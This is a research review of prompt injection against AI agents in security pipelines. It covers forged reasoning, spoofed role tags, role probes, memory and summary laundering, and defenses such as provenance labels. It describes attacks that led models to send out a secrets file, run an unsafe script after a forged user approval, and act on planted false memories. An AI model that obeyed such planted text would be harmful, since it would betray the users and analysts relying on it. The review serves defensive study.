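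A common software option keeps imitated tags as ordinary text, but only for tokens that a model's settings declare special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and found 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of them, the option missed the markers that surround tool calls or tool output, which an attacker would want for forging a tool message.

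*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models remain vulnerable even when the false tags are only ordinary text. The planted messages combined imitated tags with requests a real user might make. In a test with everyday tasks such as managing email and calendars, the attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5 percent.

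They also used AgentDojo to test whether models treated a false user like a real one. Claude Opus 5 carried out the attacker's tasks 28.6 percent of the time when the user requested them and 29.7 percent when the request was planted in a tool result. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 49.8 and 47.8 percent. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.8, at 34.8 and 22.0 percent. These tests let the attacker insert any characters, so a tool that removed some of them might do better.

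Edelman and colleagues present this as a partial disagreement with Zhan and colleagues, who found that imitated tags were much weaker without the special tokens. The two results may be compatible, since the studies tested different models and used different text. Zhan and colleagues used a fixed block of text for each model family, while Edelman and colleagues matched the content to the role it imitated. Imitated tags seem to depend less on special tokens when the words around them are also convincing.

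None of these experiments reproduces Gaslight's approach. They measured whether a model would carry out an attacker's request, while Gaslight's messages mostly report failures and leave the model to decide how to respond. Such messages may not need to imitate a higher role, because the pipeline's real status line can have the same tool tag as the sample.

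## Why can a model mistake planted text for its own reasoning?

Ye and colleagues argue that models trust their earlier reasoning without rechecking each step, because reasoning would save no work if every step had to be checked again before use. They argue that an attacker can exploit this trust with text that sounds like reasoning.

Ye and colleagues attribute the success of forged reasoning to role confusion, in which a model treats text as coming from the role it sounds like, regardless of its tag. They tested the attack on a range of models and then measured what happened inside some of them.

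### Forged reasoning on a web page

In the test closest to a security pipeline, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarize a web page. The agent could run commands on a computer, and its folder contained a file of secrets. The pages were 100 Wikipedia articles, each in two versions. One version hid a command, worded like a user's request, to send the secrets to an outside server. The other contained the same command plus a paragraph of forged reasoning that justified it. Both versions reached the agent under the tool tag, as the photograph script would. The real user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page.

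The command alone succeeded in 26 percent of runs on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, and in 0 to 2 percent on every other model. With the forged reasoning, it succeeded in 56 to 70 percent of runs on all of them. Ye and colleagues counted a run as a success if the agent tried to send the file, even if the upload failed. They used a language model to judge this, and all 200 classifications stayed the same when they tried other judges.

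The attack also worked in chat. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4 percent of harmful requests, but they complied with about 60 percent on average when the user's message included forged reasoning.

The forged paragraph clearly caused the difference in results, since the command was the same in both versions of the page. But this doesn't show that the models took the paragraph for their own reasoning. They might have recognized it as someone else's argument and found it convincing.

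### Bad arguments and plain wording

Ye and colleagues tested that possibility by repeating the chat attack with absurd justifications that had no bearing on whether the request was safe. A model that was evaluating an outsider's argument should have rejected most of these, but they succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for plausible justifications.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite each forged passage in ordinary prose, with instructions to preserve the content but remove the vocabulary and sentence structure typical of the target model's reasoning. To a human reader, the two versions make the same argument, but the attack's average success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent, with a sharp drop on every model.

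The models therefore seem to have responded mostly to how the argument was written and very little to its quality. Role confusion predicts this result, which is hard to explain if the models were simply persuaded. The rewritten passages still worked slightly better than the harmful requests alone, so the argument itself may have had a small effect.

The rewriting control has a weakness, however, because a language model told to write more normally may also make a conclusion sound less final, drop a repetition or add a qualification. Any of these could make the passage less effective without changing whose text it appears to be. The absurd justifications have less of this problem, but they show only that the models failed to scrutinize the argument, not why.

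### How a role probe works

A model's answers alone can't show whether it has mistaken where a command came from. If it obeys a command in a web page, it may have taken the command for the user's, or it may have registered that the command came from the page and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues wanted to distinguish these cases by looking at the model's internal state.

Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers for every token in the context. This list, called the token's hidden state, reflects both the token and the text before it. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover one property of a token from its hidden state, in this case the token's role.

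Real conversations would be poor training data for such a probe because nearly all the text inside their reasoning tags also sounds like reasoning. A probe trained on them could learn to detect the style instead of the role. Its results would then seem to show that models confuse style with role, even if they don't.

Ye and colleagues avoided this by using text with no natural role. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, wrapping each copy in the tags for a different role: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. The five copies had the same words, so any difference between their hidden states had to come from the tags. Some models put reasoning before the assistant's answer, which would have placed the passage later in the assistant copy, so the researchers added filler to the other copies to keep the positions comparable.

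They then trained a linear classifier on the hidden states. For a token t with hidden state hₜ, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in hₜ for each role r and converts the five sums into probabilities:

P(r | hₜ) = exp(wᵣ · hₜ + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · hₜ + bₛ)

Training sets the weights wᵣ and the constant bᵣ for each role, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the roles. The probability of the reasoning role is what Ye and colleagues call the token's CoTness, after "chain of thought":

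CoTness(t) = P(CoT | hₜ)

Userness, Toolness, Assistantness and Systemness are the corresponding probabilities for the other roles. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer they examined and mostly report results from the middle layers. They accepted a probe only if it accurately classified web text that was not in its training data and identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, which were also not in its training data.

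A CoTness of 85 percent means that the token's hidden state strongly resembles the ones that reasoning tags produce. Ye and colleagues interpret CoTness as the degree to which the model takes the token for its own reasoning. But CoTness measures only the resemblance, so showing that the model acts on it requires separate evidence.

### The same words under different tags

Ye and colleagues first used the probes on a short conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85 percent CoTness, the user's messages 3 percent, and the assistant's answers 5 percent.

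The researchers then removed all the tags. The average CoTness of the reasoning was still 83 percent, even though the probe had learned to detect only the effect of tags. Finally, they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, which marked the reasoning as user text. Its CoTness was 85 percent and its Userness 2 percent.

In this conversation, wording typical of reasoning affected the hidden states nearly as much as a reasoning tag did. When the wording and the tag conflicted, the wording had the stronger effect. If the software handles special tokens properly, an attacker normally can't write a genuine tag, but can still choose any wording.

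A larger test covered 200 conversations and four open models. It put real users' messages first under user tags and then under tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page or file would appear.

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
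| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness fell by 3 to 12 percentage points under tool tags, so the tags had only a small effect. If the models had relied on them, Userness would have fallen to almost nothing. Assistant-style text was even less sensitive to the change, with an Assistantness of 85 to 98 percent under tool tags.

These results from four models concern text that sounds like a user or an assistant, not text that sounds like reasoning. In their summary of the work, Ye and colleagues say that a linear probe could easily separate user and assistant text in every model they tested, but could easily separate reasoning in fewer of them, and that gpt-oss-20b was especially good for this. The internal evidence about forged reasoning therefore comes mainly from one fairly small model, which may be unusually easy to measure.

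Models also use position as a cue, and Ye and colleagues found that it mattered most for the system role. They shuffled conversations, removed the tags and inserted a correctly tagged system message at the hundredth token. The first tokens in the context had a Systemness close to 100 percent whatever they contained, while the real system message had about 5 percent. An attacker who controls a file can imitate a style but can rarely write the first words of a pipeline's context, so imitating the system role through position would be harder.

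### Measured confusion and successful attacks

If role confusion makes the attack work, the attack should succeed more often when the probe detects more confusion. Ye and colleagues checked this on gpt-oss-20b with the forged passages from the chat test. These averaged 79 percent CoTness, even though they were inside the user's message. The model's genuine reasoning averaged 68 percent, perhaps because the forgeries contained more of the features the model associates with reasoning. After the plain rewriting, the forged passages averaged 29 percent.

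The researchers tested 313 harmful requests, each with an original and a rewritten forgery, for a total of 626 attempts. They measured the CoTness of each forgery before the model began to answer and grouped the attempts by CoTness. The attack succeeded 9 percent of the time in the lowest group and 90 percent in the highest, rising fairly steadily in between.

Half of these passages were rewritten, however, and the rewriting lowered both CoTness and success. Pooling two groups that differ so much would produce an upward slope even if CoTness predicted nothing within either group. Further tests, in which the researchers changed one aspect of the style at a time, make the pattern more convincing. The change that affected CoTness least lowered it from 79 to 75 percent, and success fell from 61 to 58 percent. The change that affected it most lowered CoTness to 42 percent and success to 26 percent.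 But these changes also altered the text, so they could have weakened the attack in some other way.

An experiment on ordinary injections avoids part of this difficulty. Ye and colleagues placed the same command to send out a secrets file in 212 different frames, many of which stated a source for it, such as the user or a tool. The frames went into Wikipedia pages that an agent had to summarize. The researchers measured the Userness of only the command's own tokens. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2 percent in the group with the lowest Userness to 70 percent in the group with the highest. An unsupported claim about who wrote the command had changed the model's internal response to identical words.

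Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that included both Userness and the role each frame declared, because frames that name the user might make better attacks for reasons unrelated to Userness. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01. Among frames that declare the same role, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8.

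### Is role confusion the cause?

Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them), repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card. The results went in the same direction, though not always by the same amount, but Mogford disagrees with the explanation. CoTness could predict compliance without causing it. For example, the style of a forged passage might raise CoTness and separately make the model comply.

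The natural test is to change the hidden states without changing the text. Mogford did this for 16 harmful requests by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed CoTness but not the success of the attack. The method was probably too weak for this result to count against role confusion. Mogford also tried a direction derived from the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should have affected compliance if any direction could, and it had almost no effect either.

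Mogford then replaced the hidden states of the forged passages with those of their rewritten versions, and the success rate fell from 75 to 25 percent. But a random change of the same size to the hidden states lowered it just as much, so the experiment doesn't show that the perceived role caused the drop.

Two of Mogford's other observations count somewhat against the theory. About 95 percent of the difference in hidden states between the original and rewritten passages lay outside the directions that the role probe reads. When Mogford compared only passages in the same style, CoTness no longer predicted which ones would succeed. Neither observation is decisive, because Mogford tested only 16 requests on one model, but pooling the 626 attempts could have hidden the second weakness there too.

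One of the three researchers behind *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* replied below Mogford's post and accepted much of this. The researcher described the probe's directions as downstream measurements of the model's sense of role, which needn't be the directions that control it. The researcher also conceded that rewriting changes many things at once, so it is hard to exclude other explanations of the forged-reasoning result. The researcher suspects that the prediction failed within a single style because CoTness varied too little there to reveal a relationship.

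In reply, the researcher puts more weight on the 1,000 attempts with a fixed command. If a hidden factor other than the perceived role explained both Userness and success, it would have to vary with genuine role tags when the content stays the same, change with false claims about the source, and lead to compliance. The researcher argues that anything meeting all these conditions is either the perceived role or part of it.

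This is a good argument, but it succeeds partly by definition. Suppose the model has no clear internal representation of "the user wrote this", only one of "this is something to act on", which user tags and false claims both strengthen. Under the reply's definition, that would still count as a component of the role. The difference doesn't matter to an attacker, but it matters to someone building a defense, because a model could become better at identifying the source of a text without becoming less inclined to act on it.

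The causal evidence is now stronger for false user commands than for forged reasoning. Steering gpt-oss-20b between tool-like and user-like states changed how often it carried out a planted command.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five ways of detecting prompt injection from a model's internal state, using two models released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. One method, a version of the role probe, measured how much planted text resembled system text. The paper scored each method by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

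The role probe scored 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for successful attacks, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed ones. Planted text therefore tended to look more like privileged text inside the model when it was about to influence the answer. A method that measured how far the model's attention moved away from the user's instruction did better, scoring 0.95 and 0.89 for successful attacks. Role confusion may be only one way planted text gains influence, or attention may just be easier to measure near the point where the model forms its answer. Gupta and Tembey didn't measure CoTness, so their results support the general theory more than its application to forged reasoning.

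### Can a model recognize its own words?

Role confusion would be less of a problem if models had some other way to know what they had written. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the reasoning samples from four large open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and asked the models whether anyone had tampered with their reasoning. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

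In early trials, the models were no better than chance at detecting changes to their reasoning when they weren't warned that it might have been changed. With a warning, they usually did only modestly better than chance. On two of the three sets of questions, most results were not significantly better than guessing even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. The models were also about as good at detecting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were noticing general abnormalities and had no special knowledge of how they reason.

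The models were best at noticing irrelevant steps. When Napa and colleagues told them that someone had inserted one, they found it between 42.5 and 89.5 percent of the time. They almost never found where a step had been deleted or paraphrased. In another test, the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the rest, and detection fell well below chance. Forged notes about a suspicious file would also be on topic, so a model may miss them too.

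These results may understate what the models could detect. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), which studies changes to a model's answers, points out that yes-or-no questions about tampering are unreliable because models are biased towards saying yes. A model that always said yes would score 50 percent in Napa and colleagues' main tests, whatever information it had. The altered text in those tests was also inside genuine reasoning tags, whereas forged reasoning in a file has a tool tag around it, which is one more clue the model could use.

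Other experiments suggest that models have some information about their own output beyond its style. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a response by Claude Opus 4.1. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident. When the researchers also inserted a representation of "bread" into the model's internal state at a point before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have compared the word with its earlier internal state, which isn't recorded in the text.

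*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a similar result for an older open model, Llama-3.1-70B, which could detect whether someone else had supplied the beginning of its answer. The model no longer detected this when the researchers replaced the internal states stored from the user's question with states that matched the supplied words.

So we can't say that a model can judge authorship only by style. In principle, this ability could help with a suspicious file. The model would read notes planted in the photograph script before it had thought about the code, so the notes would not match any earlier intention of its own. But both experiments put words into the model's own answer and then asked about them or gave the model a chance to comment. Neither tested whether a model makes this comparison unprompted while reading a long tool result.

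### Perceiving a role and memorizing an attack

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist planted text. With role perception, the model identifies the text as coming from a tool and gives it no authority, however it is phrased. With attack memorization, the model recognizes a type of attack from its training, such as a request to upload a secrets file. Both produce the same result on a familiar attack, but only role perception should work on an unfamiliar one.

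Ye and colleagues believe that current defenses rely mostly on memorization. As evidence, they cite research in which human attackers succeeded nearly every time against leading models of late 2025, although those models had almost perfect scores on standard prompt injection tests. Developers can prepare for the attacks in a fixed test, but a person can keep rephrasing an attack until it works. They also cite a test from May 2026 in which automated attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 percent against GPT-5.4.

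The distinction leaves out at least one other possibility. A model could refuse to upload a secrets file without recognizing the attack or working out who wrote the command, because uploading the file has nothing to do with summarizing a web page. This judgment helps when an attacker wants something unrelated to the task. It protects a malware scanner much less, because "benign" is one of the answers the analyst has asked the model to consider.

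The models in the forged-reasoning tests all date from 2025. The attack worked on OpenAI's models and also on three from Chinese companies, succeeding 92 percent of the time on GLM-4.6, 84 percent on Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74 percent on MiniMax-M2. These results suggest that the weakness wasn't just a side effect of how OpenAI trained its models, which had a particularly recognizable style of reasoning at the time.

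In June 2026, Ye and colleagues wrote that the leading closed models could mostly resist forged reasoning. They gave no figures, but said the models seem to do this by flagging passages that don't sound like their own thinking. If so, the models still use style to identify their own reasoning, only with a stricter test, and a closer imitation might get through.

Ye and colleagues also think this defense has a drawback. A model that can't tell where text came from can't discount forgeries without also discounting its real reasoning. It may then repeat work or abandon a correct conclusion. Its written reasoning also becomes a poorer guide to what it will do, because it no longer reliably acts on what it has written. This would be a problem for security teams whose analysts read the reasoning to check a verdict.

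A model that resists forged reasoning may still confuse other roles. In Edelman and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 treated false user messages much like real ones.

In another experiment, Claude Opus 5 did not trust a false claim just because it appeared in one of its own messages. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked the model to report an item's color code, or to abstain if it had no sufficient basis for an answer. The conversation contained a false code. The model adopted it in none of 24 trials when an earlier assistant message had stated it, but in 7 of 24 when a tool result contained it. An earlier run of the tool-result condition produced 14 of 24.

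Bronder then changed the set-up so that the user announced both a tool record and an ordinary text record in advance and asked the model to inspect them. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the plain text. A record's tag seems to have mattered less than whether the conversation presented the record as relevant to the question. Bronder's results don't contradict Ye and colleagues, because an assistant message isn't reasoning and none of the records imitated another role. But they do show that text attributed to the model can get less trust than text from a tool, the reverse of what Ye and colleagues' ranking of roles would suggest.

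### From web pages to suspicious files

Ye and colleagues tested agents that read encyclopedia pages, and counted an attack as successful if the agent took a forbidden action or answered a harmful request. They didn't test malware or log analysis. A false verdict on a file differs from both of those outcomes in ways that could help either the attacker or the defender.

An attacker who plants forged notes in a file may have an easier task, because the notes would only have to influence a judgment that the model was going to make anyway. The forged reasoning in the experiments had to overcome a model's training to refuse harmful requests and protect secrets.

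On the other hand, a model analyzing code can check planted claims against the code itself. The absurd justifications worked in chat, where the model had little to check them against. If planted notes stated that the photograph script never opens a network connection, a model that read on would find the lines that send passwords to a remote server. The web page test can't show whether the model would notice the contradiction or treat the question as settled.

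Some of the attacks that Gupta and Tembey collected are closer to security work. In one, the user asked Gemma 4 to summarize a record of a failed login, and the record contained an instruction to look for exploitable weaknesses. The model followed the instruction, but the instruction was undisguised, so this attack shows only that ordinary injection can work in a log.

If forged notes changed a malware scanner's verdict, the cause might be their false claims about the file, which the model could believe as it would a programmer's comment, rather than the model mistaking the notes for its own reasoning. The false accounts of files in *ALIBI* changed verdicts without having to pass for the model's own thoughts. To isolate the effect of role confusion, researchers would have to compare the notes with an ordinary comment that made the same claims.

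## How does planted text get into the model's own notes and memory?

A model that reads a suspicious file writes about it in its reasoning, a summary or a case note, and may repeat a false claim that an attacker planted in the file. An attacker who forges reasoning has to imitate the model's style, and the forgery still arrives under a tool tag. A repeated claim avoids both problems because the model wrote the words and they are correctly tagged as its own. Nothing then marks the claim as the attacker's when a later step uses it.

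### One false claim in four steps

Suppose the attacker has again rewritten the photograph script to send saved passwords to a remote server. This time the comment at the top reads like an ordinary programmer's note and doesn't imitate any other kind of text. It falsely states that the server belongs to the company's photo backup service.

| Step | What the text now states | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|
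| Reading | A comment describes the server as the company's backup service | The file, under the tool tag |
| Summary | The script uploads data to the company's backup service | The model, under the assistant tag |
| Handover to a second agent | The first agent found that the uploads go to the company's backup service | A colleague's completed work |
| Final report | The script sorts photographs and backs them up to a company server, so it is safe to release | The pipeline |

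The damage happens at the second step, when the model summarizes the claim without saying that it came from a comment. The second agent may never open the script, and if it does, it already has an innocent explanation for the upload. The omission looks harmless because summaries often leave out details.

Real security systems hand over work in a similar way. In *ProvAgent* (2026), an investigator agent examines signs of an attack and writes a summary of each event, and a reporter agent turns the collected results into a report for human analysts. *LEGION* (2026), a test of how well agents investigate security incidents, includes a setup in which the model gets its draft back with a reviewer's criticism. The instructions label the draft's contents "your original findings" and require a final report that incorporates them.

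A model can lose track of where a claim came from even when nobody is attacking it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a security operations center, the team that monitors an organization's systems. One alert concerned a Windows computer that had contacted a harmless service for looking up its own internet address. Password-stealing malware also uses such services, so the alert linked to a page about one of these malware programs as background. The assistant reported that malware as though it had been found on the computer, although it had written in its own draft that no matching activity had turned up there.

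This was the assistant's only clear error among the seven tickets on which it and the analysts gave opposite verdicts. It was a false alarm, whereas a malware author would want the assistant to miss a real threat. But an attacker would need the assistant to confuse background material with a finding in the same way.

### How often a summary loses the source

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured this loss in agents that save memories. In each test, an agent read outside material during one task, and a model condensed that material into a short memory for later tasks. Xu and colleagues counted how often the memory presented the material as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed.

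In scenarios based on AgentDojo, this happened 95.8 to 100 percent of the time across six small open models. When one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote the memories, the agent took the attacker's unauthorized action in 49 percent of these scenarios. These figures are probably close to a worst case, because the models had instructions to write helpful memories but none to keep track of sources.

How the agent's software prepares the conversation can also affect whether a summary credits a claim to the wrong source. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, studied nine coding agents that compact their context. When a session becomes too long, the agent's software has a model summarize the conversation, then replaces the original with the summary. Before summarizing, five of the agents merge all the messages into one string, with each message's role written as an ordinary word in front of it.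 The other four keep the role in a separate field that the message text can't change.

Dabirsiaghi planted a statement that the user had already approved a command, with a forged user label in front of it. The five agents that merge messages recorded the approval as the user's own in 87 to 100 percent of runs, while the other four never did. These high rates depend on the forged label, as the attacks on chat formats do. In a separate test on an agent called pi, the same words produced a false approval in 87 percent of runs with the label and 6 percent without it. With variants of another agent's summarizing instructions, the rate without the label was 0 to 28 percent.

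So planting text without imitation looks like a fairly weak way to borrow the user's authority. The comment in the photograph script doesn't need that authority. It works if the summary states its claim as fact, whichever source the summary credits, and neither study measured how often that happens. In the agents that kept roles separate, the planted command often survived in the summary but was attributed to a document, so a second agent reading the summary can still judge the source.

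If a summary doesn't credit a planted claim to the user, summarizing again usually doesn't restore the attribution. Dabirsiaghi compacted 54 conversations five times each, and planted claims that were in the first summary were still there in the fifth. Whether the summary credited the claim to the user changed in only two of the 54 conversations.

### What agents do with a false record

One of Dabirsiaghi's experiments is close to security review. The planted text restricted editing in a certain directory. A fresh agent received the resulting summary as its memory and was given a task that required editing a file in that directory. The agent's plan avoided the file 92 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent when the user had given the restriction and 6 percent when nobody had. Dabirsiaghi infers that a reviewing agent with such a memory would skip a file that contained a backdoor. This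 is plausible, but the experiment scored plans for an editing task and included no backdoor.

A false record can also reverse a conclusion the model has already reached. Dabirsiaghi ran full sessions in which pi fetched a setup guide containing one forged line. In one session, pi inspected the guide's installation script, listed several security concerns and declined to run it. The summary kept the concerns but added that the user had now approved the script. When the user asked what was next, pi ran it within two seconds. This sequence occurred in three of six sessions with the forged line and in none of five without it. In a sixth session without the line, pi ran the script at the start, before any summary existed.

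The attack mostly failed when the summary kept the model's objections. Dabirsiaghi gave two models conversations in which the agent had clearly explained why the script was unsafe, then added forgeries, including fake reasoning that declared the script verified. The agent ran the script in one of 40 attempts. Some summaries included a note that the claimed verification didn't match the tool results. A forged user approval can't be caught this way, because nothing in the conversation can show that the user didn't give it.

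Forged reasoning worked much better in Ye and colleagues' chat and web page tests, where the model had no record of its own contrary findings. A scanner that records its objections in full, with the lines of code they rest on, may therefore have some protection when it later summarizes its work. Dabirsiaghi's objections were unusually thorough, so ordinary notes may protect it less.

### Reasoning that outlasts the planted text

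If a pipeline finds and deletes planted text halfway through an analysis, the model may already have written several paragraphs that depend on it. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that deals with this problem and measures how much the problem matters.

The defense acts when an agent is about to do something consequential, such as sending a message. It estimates how much each part of the context supports the proposed action by removing that part and calculating the probability again. For an action Y, a context C and a part X, the support is

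Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

The defense divides this by the length of the action's text, so that long actions don't distort the comparison. If a tool result supports the action more than the user's request does, a second model removes the suspicious instructions from that result. The software then replaces the agent's reasoning from that point on with a placeholder, and the agent plans again.

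Across all models and attacks, the average attack success rate was 0.29 percent with the placeholder and 1.75 percent when the software cleaned the tool result but left the reasoning in place. The old reasoning let a few attacks succeed, but most failed once the instruction was removed.

These attacks tried to make an agent do something the user hadn't asked for. A false belief about a file may persist more easily, because it fits the task and gives the agent no reason to reconsider, but Kim and colleagues didn't test that. Their detection method doesn't transfer well to malware analysis, where a sound verdict should depend more on the file than on the analyst's question.

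In *SEAL* (2026), a study of attacks hidden in tool descriptions, the attack's persistence likewise depended on the model's own reasoning. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, stopped responding to the attack in later rounds, but when the researchers put a related phrase at the start of its reasoning, the attack's success rate rose from 0 to about 90 percent.

### Following a mistaken partial solution

Experiments with mathematics problems show more directly what happens when a model continues from reasoning that contains an error. The error is in the model's own chain of thought, as a planted claim would be if the model restated it.

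Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, used school-level problems that a model had solved four times out of four. They cut one of its correct solutions short, replaced the next passage with a plausible but misleading one written by GPT-5, and let the model continue. Four open models then reached the right answer only 12 to 15 percent of the time. Training on solutions corrupted this way raised this to 96 to 99 percent, so the weakness isn't inherent to models of this size (1.5 to 8 billion parameters).

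Li and colleagues also mention that stronger models can be worse at recovering, though they cite *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) for this and didn't measure it themselves. Li and Goyal tested 15 open models by interrupting each model's reasoning with part of its own reasoning about a different problem. AM-Thinking-32B, the best model on the mathematics benchmarks, recovered 33.4 percent of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4 percent.

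Qwen3-30B-A3B scored almost as well as AM-Thinking-32B on the benchmarks and recovered 87.8 percent of the time, so that contrast isn't a general rule. Li and Goyal describe recovery as "largely orthogonal" to benchmark performance, meaning that benchmark scores do little to predict recovery. A security team can't assume that a stronger model will be safer, but the results don't show that it will be more easily misled either.

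The kind of error may matter more. DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model in both studies, recovered from unrelated reasoning 53 or 82 percent of the time, depending on the question set, but recovered from a misleading step in the same problem only 14 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the studies used different problems and procedures, but it agrees with the finding by Napa and colleagues that models easily overlook an inserted step if it stays on topic, as a false claim about a file would.

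In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), models trained on failed solutions to doubt their earlier reasoning were less misled by a wrong start, but they also benefited less from a correct one. When they had to continue from the first 30 percent of a wrong solution, their accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.5 percentage points, compared with 12 points for an ordinary model.

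None of these experiments involved code or malware. A model can also redo a mathematics problem from the question alone, but it can't tell from the photograph script who owns the server.

### False memories that wait

If the pipeline saves a claim that the model has restated, the claim can persist after the analysis ends. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied "sleeper" memory poisoning, in which a document causes an assistant to store a false memory about its user that takes effect in a later conversation. One model wrote the planted text and revised it, using criticism from another model, until it reliably made assistants save whatever memory the attacker wanted.

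Pulipaka and colleagues measured separately whether the assistant wrote the memory, whether the memory system later retrieved it, and whether the assistant then acted on it. The table gives results for memories meant to change what an agent does, when later requests were on a related subject.

| Model | Wrote the false memory | System retrieved it later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
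| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The widely repeated range of 60 to 89 percent comes from the last column, which leaves out every attempt that failed at an earlier stage. Across all three stages, these attacks succeeded in 3 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted mainly by not writing the false memory, but once one was in place, the model acted on it more than half the time.

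When the later request was on an unrelated subject, the system retrieved the memory only 13 to 18 percent of the time, and complete attacks succeeded at most 5 percent of the time. However, *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found that several attacks on agents' memories still had high success rates after five harmless interactions.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested general assistants, so applying their findings to malware analysis is an inference. The nearest equivalent there would be a stored note that the attacker's server belongs to the backup service. A pipeline would be most likely to retrieve the note when another file contacted the same server, which is when it would help the attacker.

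### Cleaning up what the model has written

Removing planted text after the model has read it doesn't remove the reasoning, summaries, handover notes and memories the model derived from it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that existing defenses against prompt injection don't adequately cover memory poisoning. They also found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit, which is a reason to save fewer notes.

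One remedy is to attach a source label to each note and keep it through every summary. The software has to record this label when the text first arrives, because the note's wording may not reveal its source later. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites a proof of this by Louck, who showed that an agent's own summary, an echo from a trusted tool or invented corroboration can hide an untrusted origin.

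Xu and colleagues turned the idea into a rule. A claim in memory has no more authority than its least trusted source:

authority(claim) ≤ min authority(source)

A claim has only as much authority as its least authoritative source, and only an event recorded by the software, such as a user's confirmation, can raise that level. A sentence in memory saying that the user confirmed something has no effect. Before a risky action, ordinary code checks whether the supporting memories have enough authority. In the tests, no unauthorized high-risk action got through when the authority labels were correct. That result follows largely from the rule itself, so protection in a deployment would depend on whether the software assigns the labels correctly. *MemLineage* (2026) similarly labels memory entries so that content from an outside source stays marked from one session to the next.

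Malware analysis needs finer labels than these, because almost everything a model learns about a sample comes from the sample itself, and a single "untrusted" label would apply to nearly every note. A useful note about the photograph script would separate the author's claim that the server is for backups from the fact that the code sends saved passwords to it. Software can help by marking comments before the model reads them, but an attacker also chooses the names and text strings in the code.

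Another remedy is to discard everything the model wrote after it read the planted text, including notes that other agents received, and repeat the analysis from a clean context on a cleaned copy. Source labels show which notes to discard. Kim and colleagues warn that erasing reasoning makes failures harder to investigate, so the pipeline should keep the old text in a log that the model doesn't read.

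The pipeline can also check notes against the original material. Dabirsiaghi tested a program that checks each statement a summary attributes to the user against the user's actual messages. It caught 77 percent of the false attributions and wrongly rejected 2 percent of legitimate content, though no attacker had yet tried to get around it. In malware analysis, *Malaika* (2026) uses a reviewer agent to check a report's claims against the evidence. Without the reviewer, the system found slightly more of the malware's real techniques but also reported more techniques that the malware didn't use.

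Such checks work only if the evidence can contradict the claim. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) gave security agents false write-ups about how to exploit vulnerable software. In one exercise, the agent rejected the write-up after finding code that contradicted it. In another, the agent accepted a false claim about an outside component that it couldn't inspect. The agents were attacking software rather than judging files, and the false text came from a document collection instead of their own notes, but the same limit applies to the photograph script. A second look at the code would show that it sends passwords, but not whether the server belongs to the company. To check that, the pipeline would have to consult something the attacker didn't write, such as the company's own list of servers.

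## How often does planted text change a security verdict?

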